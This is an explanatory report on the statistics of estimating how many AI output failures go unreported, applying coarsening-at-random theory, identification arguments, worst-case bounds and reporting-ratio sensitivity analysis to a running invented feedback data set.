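# Estimating unreported AI failures from self-selected reports: what coarsening at random allows

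## Reports, silence and incomplete data

Estimating unreported AI failures is a problem in the statistics of incomplete data. A widely used AI system produces many outputs, some of which are harmful or wrong. Users report a few of these, as do monitors, which are automated classifiers or language models that flag bad outputs. The rest go unreported, and the task is to estimate their number from the reports.

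Here, a failure is an output that is harmful or wrong by some stated standard, whether or not anyone notices. If a chatbot invents a citation, that is a failure whether a student catches it or copies it into an essay, but the student can report it only if they catch it.

Most reporting of AI failures is voluntary. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found few legal duties to report as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require those reports to be published. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only the most serious events at a handful of frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how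 often it does harm per use. A company that logs its own outputs knows the total usage and can account for it, but still has the difficult task of separating the failure rate from people's readiness to report.

The goal is to estimate the failure rate p, the share of all outputs that fail. Multiplying p by the number of outputs gives the number of failures, and subtracting the reported failures gives the number that went unreported.

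This report uses one invented data set throughout. A system produces 1,000,000 outputs. Users report 300 as failures and 2,700 as good, and leave the other 997,000 without comment. A verdict is a report that an output is or is not a failure. Silence is the absence of a verdict, so the output may be fine, or it may be a failure that nobody noticed or bothered to report.

Real feedback rates are of the same order as 0.3% of outputs. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an AI coding assistant inside Google that shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 36,000 turns of conversation with it and pressed one of the buttons on about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

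The same 300 reports could come from a million outputs with a failure rate of 1% or 10%. At 1%, 9,700 of the 10,000 failures went unreported. At 10%, 99,700 of the 100,000 failures did.

### The coarse-data model

*Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) gives a general model for observations like these, which are called coarse data. The investigator sees only a set of values that contains the value of interest. For example, someone who gives her age as "forty-something" has supplied the set of ages from 40 to 49. Rounded, censored and missing data are all special cases. A missing answer is the extreme case, where the set contains every possible value.

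For a single AI output there are two possible values, "fail" and "good". A failure verdict is the one-element set {fail}, a good verdict is {good}, and silence is the set {fail, good}. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, works with pairs made up of a true value and an observed set that contains it. Here there are four such pairs:

- a failure that draws a failure verdict
- a failure that meets silence
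- a good output that draws a good verdict
- a good output that meets silence

The reporting mechanism is the probability of each observation given the true value (the statistical literature calls it the coarsening mechanism). In symbols it is a collection of numbers

λ(w, U) = P(the observation is U, given that the true value is w).

For each true value, these probabilities add up to one, so with two true values and three possible observations, only two of the probabilities are free. Here r is the probability that a failure receives a verdict, and s is the probability that a good output does. The probability of silence is then 1 − r for a failure and 1 − s for a good output.

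These two numbers summarize a lot of human behavior. For example, r depends on whether the user knew enough to see the mistake, whether she cared, and whether she could find the button. The model requires only the resulting probabilities, not a theory of the behavior behind them, but nobody in the running example knows those probabilities.

### Two likelihoods

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown numbers. Values that make it large fit the data well. Coarse data have two likelihoods, and much of the later argument is about when an investigator may use the simpler one.

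The observed-data likelihood takes the reporting mechanism into account. It multiplies together, over all outputs, the probability of making exactly the observation that occurred. An output fails and draws a verdict with probability p·r. It is good and draws a verdict with probability (1 − p)·s. Silence takes up whatever probability remains. For the running data, then,

L_OD(p, r, s) = [p·r]³⁰⁰ × [(1 − p)·s]²⁷⁰⁰ × [1 − p·r − (1 − p)·s]⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰.

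The face-value likelihood leaves the mechanism out. It treats each observation as the bare fact that the true value lies in the observed set. A failure verdict contributes p, and a good verdict contributes 1 − p. Silence contributes the probability that an output is either a failure or good, which is 1:

L_FV(p) = p³⁰⁰ × (1 − p)²⁷⁰⁰ × 1⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰.

The 997,000 silent outputs no longer affect the likelihood, which is now the same as for a sample of 3,000 outputs with 300 failures and peaks at p = 10%. This estimate is reliable only if silence was equally probable for failures and for good outputs, an assumption called coarsening at random.

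Both formulas assume that the outputs are independent draws, but real reports come in clumps, since one annoyed user may flag twenty responses in a row. Clumping makes an estimate less precise than the formulas indicate. The next difficulty is unrelated to clumping and would remain even with unlimited independent outputs.

### Why the counts do not fix the failure rate

The observed-data likelihood is largest when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, which requires p·r = 0.0003 and (1 − p)·s = 0.0027. These are two equations in three unknowns, so an investigator can choose almost any failure rate p and solve for a reporting mechanism, r and s, that fits the data.

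| Failure rate p | Chance that a failure draws a verdict (r) | Chance that a good output draws a verdict (s) | Unreported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.270% | 700 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.273% | 9,700 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99,700 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 0.54% | 499,700 |

Every row predicts 300 failure verdicts, 2,700 good verdicts and 997,000 silences, and the likelihood is exactly the same in each. In the top row, the system is quite reliable and its users are vigilant about failures. In the bottom row, half of the system's outputs are bad, and users are nine times as likely to comment on a good output as on a failure. The bottom row may be hard to believe, but the reasons for doubting it come from outside knowledge about users and systems, not from the counts.

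Jaeger proves the general version. If neither the reporting mechanism nor the distribution of true values is restricted, a distribution maximizes the likelihood exactly when some mechanism combines with it to reproduce the observed frequencies. Filling in the incomplete observations in any way and counting the results gives such a distribution. For example, labeling the 997,000 silent outputs by coin toss produces a failure rate that fits the data as well as any other. Only the verdicts limit the rate, because at least 300 outputs failed and at least 2,700 did not.

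This problem is a lack of identification. Data identify a quantity when the distribution of what can be observed, together with the assumptions made, allows only one value for it. Identification is separate from sample size. An opinion poll of fifty people gives a poor estimate of an identified quantity, and more interviews will improve it. Here, a million more outputs reported in the same way would not rule out any row of the table.

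Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give an example that closely matches the problem of unreported failures. An outcome is either 0 or 1, and the investigator sees it for only some units. The distribution of the observable data depends only on the share of units whose outcome she sees and the rate of 1s among them. The rate of 1s among the unseen units could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing that distribution, so the data do not identify it. The data also do not identify the overall rate, because it is an average of the seen and unseen rates, weighted by the share of units in each group.

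In the running data the share of outputs with a verdict is 0.3%, and the failure rate among them is 10%. Write q for the failure rate among the silent outputs. Then

p = 0.003 × 0.10 + 0.997 × q.

The value of p depends almost entirely on q, the only number on the right that the reports give no information about. An assumption can fill this gap. For example, if whether an output receives a verdict is independent of whether it fails, then q must also be 10%, and the data identify p. Methods for estimating unreported failures differ mainly in whether they fill the gap with an assumption about reporting, a range for q, or new data.

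### Saturated and parametric models

Assumptions can also be about the outputs rather than the reports. A saturated model allows every probability distribution over the categories, while a parametric model, as the term is used here, allows only some of them. The running example has used a saturated model, since it has two categories and lets the failure rate be anything from 0 to 1.

The difference between a saturated model and a restricted one matters more once outputs have a second feature. Suppose each output is either code or prose, which makes four categories: failing code, good code, failing prose and good prose. The saturated model allows any four probabilities that add up to one. A model in which failure is independent of the kind of output has two free parameters, the share of code and the failure rate, so code and prose must fail equally often.

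Jaeger (2006), in *The AI&M Procedure for Learning from Incomplete Data*, gives a numerical example of such an independence model. His two variables are abstract, but here they can stand for whether an output is code or prose and whether it fails. Half of all outputs are code, and a fifth of each kind fail. Every prose output gets a verdict, as does half of the failing code, but good code never does. Out of every 100 outputs, the investigator then sees 10 failing and 40 good prose outputs, 5 failing code outputs, and 45 code outputs with no verdict.

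Under the saturated model, anywhere from none to all of the 45 silent outputs could be failures, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere between 15% and 60%. The independence model allows only one rate, because code must fail as often as prose, which fails in 10 of 50 outputs, or 20%. Jaeger confirms that the likelihood has a unique maximum at the true values even when the reporting mechanism is unrestricted.

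This large gain depends entirely on one assumption. If code fails more often than prose, the 20% estimate is wrong, yet the four observed frequencies could be exactly the same.

### One-sided and two-sided reporting

Unlike many real collections of reports, the running data include reports of good outputs as well as failures. This is called two-sided reporting. In one-sided reporting, people report only failures, so a good output always appears as silence and s is zero. A thumbs-down button alone produces one-sided reports, and adding a thumbs-up button makes them two-sided. A monitor that only raises alarms is also one-sided.

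Incident databases are the most prominent one-sided source in AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which Mengesha and colleagues use, both collect news reports of individual incidents, and newspapers don't cover chatbot conversations in which nothing went wrong.

Without the 2,700 good verdicts, the running example consists of 300 reported failures and 999,700 silences. The observed-data likelihood then depends on p and r only through their product. The counts fix p·r, the rate of *reported* failures, at 0.0003, but they don't determine the failure rate p or the reporting rate r separately. The face-value likelihood becomes p³⁰⁰, which is largest when p is 100%, so an investigator who took these one-sided reports at face value would conclude that every output fails.

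Two-sided reports at least identify the failure rate among outputs that received a verdict. How far that rate applies to outputs without a verdict depends on r and s.

### Incomplete but not wrong

All of this assumes that the data are, in Jaeger's words, "incomplete, not incorrect", meaning that the observed set always contains the true value. Silence always satisfies this condition because it rules out neither a good output nor a failure. A verdict satisfies it only if the person or monitor who gave it was right, because the four pairs listed above don't include a good output reported as a failure.

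Users do make false reports, which violate the premise. Nam and colleagues note that feedback records what the user perceived, so a developer may be frustrated by a correct response she does not understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

Even if users very rarely report good outputs as failures, these mistakes can account for a large share of the reports, because good outputs may far outnumber reports. Suppose that 1% of the million outputs fail, and that users wrongly report one good output in 10,000. That makes 99 false reports, about a third of the 300. With false reports possible, we also can't conclude from the 300 reports that at least 300 outputs failed, which was the one conclusion that had looked safe.

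Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same conclusion when they treat database counts as a hard lower bound on harm. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries from 2025 fully matched, and the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Three of the twelve described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A lower bound based on such entries is only as reliable as the interpretation of each entry. To correct for false reports, an investigator has to find out how often they occur by checking some of the outputs herself.

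## The case for ignoring how reports arise

Nobody knows r and s in the running example, and finding them would mean studying why people press feedback buttons. Leaving both numbers out and analyzing just the 3,000 verdicts would be much easier, and statisticians have worked out conditions under which this is legitimate.

Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, noted that most articles on missing values assumed the values were missing at random and ignored what caused the gaps. His later paper, *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), gives two conditions that justify ignoring the cause in likelihood and Bayesian analyses. The data must be missing at random, and the parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from the parameters under study. Heitjan and Rubin extended both conditions from missing values to coarse data in general. Jaeger points out that Dawid and Dickey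 independently proposed similar conditions in 1977, in a paper on selectively reported data, and he takes the term "face-value likelihood" from them.

Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) observe in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* that the missing-data mechanism is hard to model and that the data often identify its parameters poorly. Jaeger adds that some assumption about the mechanism is needed anyway, because without one the range of distributions that fit the data is usually too wide to be useful. An investigator who has to assume something may reasonably start with the assumption that allows the mechanism to be ignored.

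### Coarsening at random

Coarsening at random (CAR) is the assumption that an observed set was equally likely under every true value it contains. Missing at random (MAR) is the special case in which each variable is either fully observed or missing.

A verdict leaves only one possible value, so verdicts satisfy CAR automatically. For silence, CAR requires that

1 − r = 1 − s, or simply r = s.

An analyst can ignore how reports arise, whether users comment on one output in ten or one in ten thousand, as long as they comment on failures and good outputs at the same rate. The verdicts alone cannot show whether real users do this.

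Coarsening at random (CAR) is a strong assumption when each output has only two possible values and nothing else is recorded about it. It then amounts to missing completely at random, where every case has the same probability of being missing. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. CAR becomes less demanding when the investigator records more about each output.

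Jaeger separates two versions of the assumption:

- Weak CAR requires equal probabilities only for true values that have a positive probability of occurring.
- Strong CAR requires them for all true values, including those that never occur.

Weak and strong CAR differ only when p is 0% or 100%. If every output fails, so that p is 100%, s is the probability that a good output would have drawn a verdict had there been one. Weak CAR allows s to take any value, whereas strong CAR still requires it to equal r. In the running data, users reported both failures and good outputs, so both have positive probability and the two versions are equivalent.

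Authors also disagree about whether the condition must hold only for the observations that were made or for all those that could have been made. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) recounts an exchange of letters about a data set with no gaps. Heitjan wrote that the data were missing at random because nothing was missing. Diggle replied that they were not, because the chance of a gap had depended on the value that might have been missing. Each was right under his own definition. According to another paper by Jaeger, *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2005), the narrower definition is enough to justify an inference from the observation at hand, but frequentist methods need the broader one because their guarantees concern repeated samples. The two definitions agree in the running example because silence is the only possible incomplete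 observation, and it occurred 997,000 times.

### How the mechanism drops out

Write v for the common value of r and s, the probability that any output draws a verdict. The observed-data likelihood then becomes

L_OD(p, v) = [p·v]³⁰⁰ × [(1 − p)·v]²⁷⁰⁰ × [1 − v]⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰

= { v³⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − v)⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ } × { p³⁰⁰ × (1 − p)²⁷⁰⁰ }.

The first bracket depends only on reporting, and the second is the face-value likelihood. To compare two failure rates, the investigator divides the likelihood of one by the likelihood of the other. The first bracket cancels, so the result is the same whatever v is.

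The same step works for any number of categories. The probability of observing a set U is a sum over the true values in it:

P(U is observed) = Σ P(w) · λ(w, U), for all w in U.

Under CAR, λ(w, U) is the same for every w in the sum, so it factors out as λ(U). The sum is then λ(U) × P(U), where P(U) is the probability that the true value lies in U. Multiplying over all observations gives a factor for the mechanism times the face-value likelihood.

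For the running data, CAR therefore justifies the face-value estimate of 300/3,000, or 10%. It implies that the 997,000 outputs without verdicts fail at the same rate as those with them, which gives 99,700 unreported failures.

The likelihood also gives a range around this estimate, called a likelihood interval, which contains every value whose likelihood exceeds some fraction of the maximum. Seaman and colleagues cite Fisher's suggestion of one-fifteenth. With that fraction, the interval for the failure rate is about 8.8% to 11.3%, or roughly 87,000 to 113,000 unreported failures. This range reflects only the limited number of verdicts, and doesn't account for a possible difference between r and s, which could matter far more.

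If they do differ, the estimate goes wrong. The share of failures among verdicts settles, in a large sample, at

p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·s],

and for any failure rate strictly between 0 and 100% this equals p only when r = s. So CAR is necessary here as well as sufficient. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* proves a general result of this kind: when the model for the full data is rich enough (technically, a complete family of distributions), frequentist inference that ignores the mechanism is valid if and only if the data are missing at random.

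### Parameter distinctness

The first bracket cancels only if v has no known connection with p. Suppose a company has learned from earlier products that people comment more on all outputs, good and bad, when a system is less reliable, and that v is always one-twentieth of p. Users still comment on failures and good outputs at the same rate, so CAR holds. But the share of outputs that receive a verdict is now evidence about the failure rate. Three thousand verdicts on a million outputs suggest a v of 0.3% and therefore a p of 6%, while the balance of failure and good verdicts suggests a p of 10%. The full likelihood, with v = p/20, peaks at about 6.2%. The face-value likelihood still gives 10% because it ignores the number of verdicts, which is the more informative part of the data.

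Parameter distinctness rules out connections like this. It requires that every failure rate the model allows be possible with every reporting mechanism it allows. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, illustrate the idea with two quantities that can each be 0 or 1. Learning one quantity doesn't narrow down the other if all four combinations are possible. But if (1, 1) is ruled out and one quantity is 1, the other must be 0. In a Bayesian analysis, the investigator's prior beliefs about p and v must be independent too.

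*A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) describes distinctness more modestly, as meaning that the investigator has no relationship to enforce between the two sets of parameters. Distinctness in this sense is usually easy to accept, because few people who collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks know of a formula that links the overall rate of clicking to the failure rate.

Investigators often justify the face-value likelihood by assuming both CAR and distinctness. Jaeger objects that a model's other assumptions already determine whether distinctness holds, so investigators aren't free to assume it. Whether distinctness follows from CAR depends on the version of CAR.

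Strong CAR implies distinctness if it is the only assumption about the mechanism. (The company in the example also assumed that v = p/20.) The definition of strong CAR doesn't involve the failure rate, so it permits the same mechanisms at every failure rate. Weak CAR doesn't imply distinctness, because the mechanisms it permits depend on which true values can occur. It permits only mechanisms with r = s when p is strictly between 0% and 100%, but any s when p is 100%.

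An example of Jaeger's with three categories shows that this can change the answer. Let an output be good, slightly wrong or badly wrong, and suppose there are just three observations. One user says the output was "nothing terrible", which leaves good and slightly wrong. Another says "something is off", which leaves slightly wrong and badly wrong. The third user is silent. Two explanations compete:

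| Explanation | Face-value likelihood | Largest mechanism part under weak CAR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output is slightly wrong | 1 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| Half are good, half are badly wrong | 1/4 | 4/27 | 1/27 |

The face-value likelihood favors the first explanation by four to one, because "slightly wrong" is compatible with all three observations. Under weak CAR, the two explanations have equal likelihood.

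The tie comes from the mechanism. A slightly wrong output could lead to any of the three observations, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and the data are most probable when each is 1/3. If no output is slightly wrong, each true value could lead to only two of the observations. An investigator can then give each of the two remarks a probability of 2/3 and silence 1/3, which makes the data four times as probable. Strong CAR forbids this because it applies to slightly wrong outputs even if none exist, and for such an output those probabilities would add up to 5/3. The four-to-one preference therefore stands under strong CAR.

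The problem is less serious when the model is saturated, because Jaeger proves that maximizing the face-value likelihood then also gives a maximum of the weak-CAR likelihood, though there may be other maxima, as there are here. Assuming that every category has positive probability also avoids the problem, because it makes weak CAR behave like strong CAR.

### Fair evidence

Many people find a second way of expressing CAR easier to think about. It distinguishes learning that the true value lies in a set from learning that someone reported that set.

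Jaeger illustrates the difference with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door A. The host, who never opens the contestant's door or the one with the prize, opens door B and reveals a goat. The prize must be behind A or C, and a contestant who conditions on that fact alone gives each a probability of 1/2. But the host was certain to open B if the prize was behind C, and would have opened it only half the time if the prize was behind A. The correct probabilities are therefore 1/3 for A and 2/3 for C.

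Now suppose the host opens a door before he hears the contestant's choice, picking at random between the two doors without the prize. He opens B with probability one half whether the prize is behind A or C. CAR holds, so one half is the correct probability for each unopened door.

Jaeger calls the general condition fair evidence. For every set U that could be observed and every value w in it,

P(w, given that U is observed) = P(w, given that the true value is in U).

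He proves that this is equivalent to weak CAR. Gill, van der Laan and Robins had claimed that it was equivalent to strong CAR, a mistake he traces to applying Bayes' rule to events of zero probability. He considers the equivalence an important argument for the weak version, because fair evidence is exactly what justifies ordinary updating on an observation.

Silence rules nothing out, so for silence the condition becomes

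P(fail, given silence) = p.

In other words, someone who hears that an output drew no verdict should be no more and no less suspicious of it than before.

This formulation can mislead when verdicts are rare. If 1% of outputs fail, and 3% of failures and 0.273% of good outputs draw a verdict, then silence has a probability of 97% for a failure and 99.7% for a good output. The failure rate among silent outputs is 0.97%, close to the overall 1%. Yet an investigator who assumes CAR will estimate a failure rate of 10%, ten times too high, because her estimate comes from the verdicts and a failure is eleven times as likely as a good output to draw one. When nearly all outputs draw no verdict, an investigator who wants to defend CAR has to compare r with s directly, because silence can be nearly as common for failures as for good outputs even when r is many times s.

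### Adjusting for recorded features

So far each output has been either a failure or not, with nothing else known about it. Companies usually know more, such as the kind of task or the length of the conversation. CAR can hold within each group of similar outputs even if it does not hold for the outputs as a whole.

In a medical example from Jaeger, doctors give every patient a first test and give a second test only to those who were positive on the first. A patient's first result fully determines whether there is a second. For a patient who was negative on the first test, the second result is missing with probability one, whether it would have been positive or negative. The data are still missing at random, because the gaps depend only on something the doctors recorded.

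Suppose the million outputs in the running example consist of 900,000 casual ones and 100,000 coding ones, and that the verdicts divide as follows.

| | Casual | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Verdicts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Failure verdicts | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Failure rate among verdicts | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Estimated failures | 45,000 | 20,000 | 65,000 |
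| Estimated unreported failures | 44,900 | 19,800 | 64,700 |

The true value can now be failing casual, good casual, failing coding or good coding. If a user doesn't comment on a coding output, the true value could be either failing coding or good coding. CAR requires coding users to be as likely to stay silent about a failing output as about a good one, and the same for casual users. It doesn't require coding users to comment as often as casual users.

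Under this assumption the failure rate in each group is the rate among its verdicts, and the overall rate is an average weighted by the groups' shares of all outputs:

p = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

The earlier figure of 10% was also an average of 5% and 20%, but with the wrong weights. Coding outputs make up a tenth of all outputs but a third of the verdicts, so the raw average gives them more than three times their proper weight. Reweighting corrects this by counting each verdict on a coding output as 100 outputs and each verdict on a casual output as 450. The 200 failure verdicts on coding outputs and the 100 on casual outputs then represent 200 × 100 + 100 × 450 = 65,000 failures.

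The two estimates rest on different assumptions, which can't both be true of these data. If CAR holds within each group, 300 of 65,000 failures (0.46%) received a verdict, compared with 2,700 of 935,000 good outputs (0.29%). Overall, a failure would then be 1.6 times as likely as a good output to receive a verdict, only because failures are concentrated in coding, where people comment more.

The same answer comes out of the face-value likelihood. Dickey, Jiang and Kadane (1983), in *Bayesian Methods for Multinomial Sampling with Missing Data Using Multiple Hypergeometric Functions*, describe its general form: an observation that fails to distinguish between some categories contributes the sum of their probabilities. Let c be the share of outputs that are coding, a the failure rate of casual outputs and b that of coding outputs. Silence on a coding output contributes c·b + c·(1 − b), which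 is just c. The whole likelihood is

L_FV(a, b, c) = c¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − c)⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ × b²⁰⁰ × (1 − b)⁸⁰⁰ × a¹⁰⁰ × (1 − a)¹⁹⁰⁰,

and it peaks at c = 10%, b = 20% and a = 5%.

The silent outputs affect this likelihood because they help determine c. Someone who analyzed only the 3,000 verdicts would get 10% again. Ignorability lets practitioners leave out only the mechanism that produced the gaps, but Seaman and colleagues warn that they may take the term to mean they can ignore the fact that some data are missing.

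To make the adjustment, the company must record the feature for silent outputs as well as for those with verdicts, or it won't know the weights. This rules out any feature that only the person giving feedback supplies, such as a complaint category. Every group also needs enough verdicts. If the company splits its outputs into 100 groups, each has an average of 30 verdicts, and for a group with none the likelihood is flat, so the failure rate there could be anything. An investigator who keeps adding features to make CAR more believable will eventually have too few verdicts in some groups.

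### Why complaints alone give a failure rate of 100%

Without the 2,700 good verdicts, the face-value likelihood peaks at a failure rate of 100%, and under CAR the full likelihood does too. With r = s = v, it is

L_OD(p, v) = { v³⁰⁰ × (1 − v)⁹⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰ } × p³⁰⁰.

For n complaints the last factor is pⁿ, so even one complaint puts the peak at 100%. With 300 complaints, a failure rate of 99% has about one-twentieth of the likelihood of 100%, and Fisher's cutoff excludes everything below 99.1%. The method gives a wrong estimate here with very little uncertainty.

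The algebra is correct, but the problem is what coarsening at random (CAR) implies about good outputs. If users comment on good outputs as readily as on failures, and a tenth of all outputs are good, then about 30 of 300 verdicts should be favorable, but none are. The obvious explanation is that people don't bother to report good outputs or have no way to do so. CAR rules this out, which leaves only the explanation that there were no good outputs to report.

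Jaeger gives a criterion that leads to the same conclusion without any maximizing. Under weak CAR, the probability of an observation, given any true value that is compatible with it and can occur, is the observation's frequency divided by the probability of its set. For each such true value these quotients must add up to one. In the two-sided data, a failure leads either to a failure verdict or to silence, so

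0.0003/p + 0.997/1 = 1,

which gives p = 10%. In the one-sided data, a good output can only lead to silence. Its single quotient is 0.9997, which falls short of one, so good outputs must have probability zero.

If the feedback form has only a thumbs-down button, s is zero by design, and the conflict follows from the definitions. Strong CAR then requires r to be zero as well, so a single complaint contradicts it. Once there is a complaint, weak CAR can hold only if every output fails. Recording more features doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies within every group that has produced a complaint.

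A few favorable reports do little to correct the estimate. If 30 users had pressed a thumbs-up button alongside the 300 who complained, the estimate would be 300/330, or 91%. Under CAR the estimate depends only on the ratio of complaints to praise, so anything that makes praise rarer, such as a smaller thumbs-up button, raises the estimated failure rate.

The opposite habit, treating every silent output as good, is just as much of an assumption. It sets r at 100% and gives a failure rate of 0.03%, while another convention about silence gives a rate of 100% from the same 300 complaints.

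The statistician Karl Broman tweeted that the first 11 socks from his laundry were all distinct, and another statistician, Rasmus Bååth, used this to estimate how many socks Broman owned. The blog post *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014) objects that readers saw the tweet only because Broman found the result remarkable. People rarely tweet about an ordinary load of laundry, so anyone using tweets to learn about socks has to model what makes people tweet. Similarly, when the only reports of AI failures are complaints, alarms from a monitor, or entries in an incident database, an estimate based on them has to model how the reports arose.

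## The case for bounding the failure rate

An investigator who can't defend any model of how reports arise can still report every failure rate that fits the data. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys the research that followed. The investigator begins with the range that the data allow when she assumes nothing about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how far each narrows the range. She may end up with a single number, but the goal is to show readers how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

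Molinari quotes a 1950 warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl that researchers should base their assumptions on prior knowledge of the subject and resist the temptation to specify a model just because it identifies the quantity they want. Researchers who assume CAR only because it lets them ignore the reporting mechanism are doing what Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against.

### The range without assumptions

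Manski's original example was a survey of homeless people. Researchers interview a sample and return six months later to see who has found a home, but they can locate only some of the people they interviewed. Anywhere from none to all of the others may have found homes.

Silent outputs raise the same problem. In the earlier formula, their failure rate q is unknown:

p = 0.003 × 0.10 + 0.997 × q.

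The failure rate p ranges from 0.03% if none of the silent outputs failed (q = 0) to 99.73% if all of them did (q = 1). The number of unreported failures is therefore between 0 and 997,000. These are called worst-case bounds, and Molinari proves that they are sharp, meaning that every rate between them fits the data and no rate outside them does. No analysis of the same data can narrow the range without an added assumption.

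The width of the range is the share of outputs that received no verdict, here 99.7 percentage points. To narrow the range to 10 points, the company would need verdicts on 90% of its outputs.

Even though this range is wide, its lower limit can settle some questions. Suppose a contract allows one failure in every 10,000 outputs. If the 300 failure verdicts are correct, the failure rate is at least three times that. This conclusion requires no assumptions about the outputs that received no verdict. With so few verdicts, though, the worst-case upper limit is too high to show that the company has met the contract.

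COVID-19 infection counts had the same problem. Manski and Molinari (2021), in *Estimating the COVID-19 infection rate*, point out that many people were not tested and that the tests were imperfect, so reported infection rates were too low, which made reported rates of severe illness per infection too high. An AI company that heard about nearly every serious harm but few minor failures would likewise overestimate how dangerous its failures are if it divided reported serious harms by reported failures.

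Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using Manski's bounds to allow for the incidents that AI incident databases miss, but they leave the empirical work to others. Their interval widens as the fraction of unreported incidents grows, and an investigator of unreported failures doesn't know that fraction.

### Dempster's construction

With only two possible values, finding the range is easy. For larger problems, Jaeger describes a method due to the statistician Arthur Dempster. It works as follows:

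1. List the possible true values in some order.
2. Replace each observation with the first value on the list that is compatible with it.
3. Count the results, which gives one distribution of true values.
4. Repeat for every other order.

The distributions that fit the data are exactly the weighted averages of the ones this produces.

In the running example, "fail" and "good" can be ordered in two ways. Putting "fail" first counts every unreported output as a failure and gives a failure rate of 99.73%, while putting "good" first counts them all as good and gives a rate of 0.03%. Weighted averages of these two rates give every rate in between.

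The method is more informative when some observations rule out only some of the possibilities. In the earlier example with three categories, one observation was "nothing terrible" (good or slightly wrong), one was "something is off" (slightly or badly wrong) and one was silence.

| Order of the categories | Good | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, slightly, badly | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
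| good, badly, slightly | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| slightly wrong first, in either order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| badly, good, slightly | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| badly, slightly, good | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The share of badly wrong outputs can be anything from zero to two-thirds. It can't be higher, because "nothing terrible" excludes one of the three outputs. Such a vague remark is less useful than a verdict, but unlike silence, it narrows the range.

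### If failures draw more comments

A mild assumption about users, called monotone reporting, narrows the range greatly. The assumption is that failures are at least as likely as good outputs to draw a verdict, so r ≥ s. Failures then make up at least as large a share of the verdicts as of all outputs. Since they make up 10% of the verdicts, p can't be more than 10%.

The range is now 0.03% to 10%, with at most 99,700 unreported failures. The upper limit equals the CAR estimate because CAR is the extreme case in which r equals s. An investigator who doubts that users comment on failures and good outputs equally often, but is sure that they comment on failures at least as often, can still use 10% as a ceiling.

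She may be wrong. People complain when something annoys them, but they can't complain about a failure they haven't noticed, and a user who got a good answer may press thumbs-up out of gratitude. If most of a system's failures are hard to spot, r could be lower than s, and the failure rate could be above 10%. Monotone reporting is much easier to believe for a coding assistant whose bad code crashes than for a chatbot whose wrong medical advice sounds plausible.

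The assumption does not help when reporting is one-sided, because s is then zero and the assumption holds automatically. The upper limit on the failure rate stays at 100%. To lower it, the investigator needs a minimum for r itself. If at least 1% of failures get reported, the failure rate is at most 0.03%/0.01, or 3%.

### Sensitivity analysis by reporting ratio

With two-sided reports, the investigator can also ask how much more often users comment on failures. The reporting ratio, k = r/s, is the probability of a verdict on a failure divided by the probability of a verdict on a good output. The odds of failure, p/(1 − p), are the number of failures for every good output. Multiplying these odds by k gives the odds of failure among outputs that received a verdict.

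Among the outputs with verdicts, the odds are

p·r / [(1 − p)·s] = [p/(1 − p)] × k.

These odds are 300 to 2,700, or 1/9. Dividing by k gives the odds for all outputs:

p/(1 − p) = (1/9)/k, and therefore p = 1/(1 + 9k).

| Reporting ratio k | Failure rate p | Unreported failures | Share of failures that draw a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2% | 181,500 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 10% | 99,700 | 0.30% |
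| 2 | 5.3% | 52,300 | 0.57% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 21,400 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10,700 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 5,200 | 5.4% |

Without any assumption, k could be anything from about 1/3,300 to 370, which gives back the original range of 99.73% to 0.03%.

A table like this makes up most of a sensitivity analysis. The investigator should also say which ratios she finds believable and why, since otherwise readers will pick the row they like. The last column can help, because someone who knows the users may have a view on whether they comment on one failure in 18 (the bottom row) or one in 600 (the top row).

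It also helps to state the ratio at which the conclusion would change. The company can claim a failure rate below 1% only if k is above 11. Readers can then debate whether users are more than eleven times as likely to comment on a failure as on a success, which is a more specific question than whether the data are biased.

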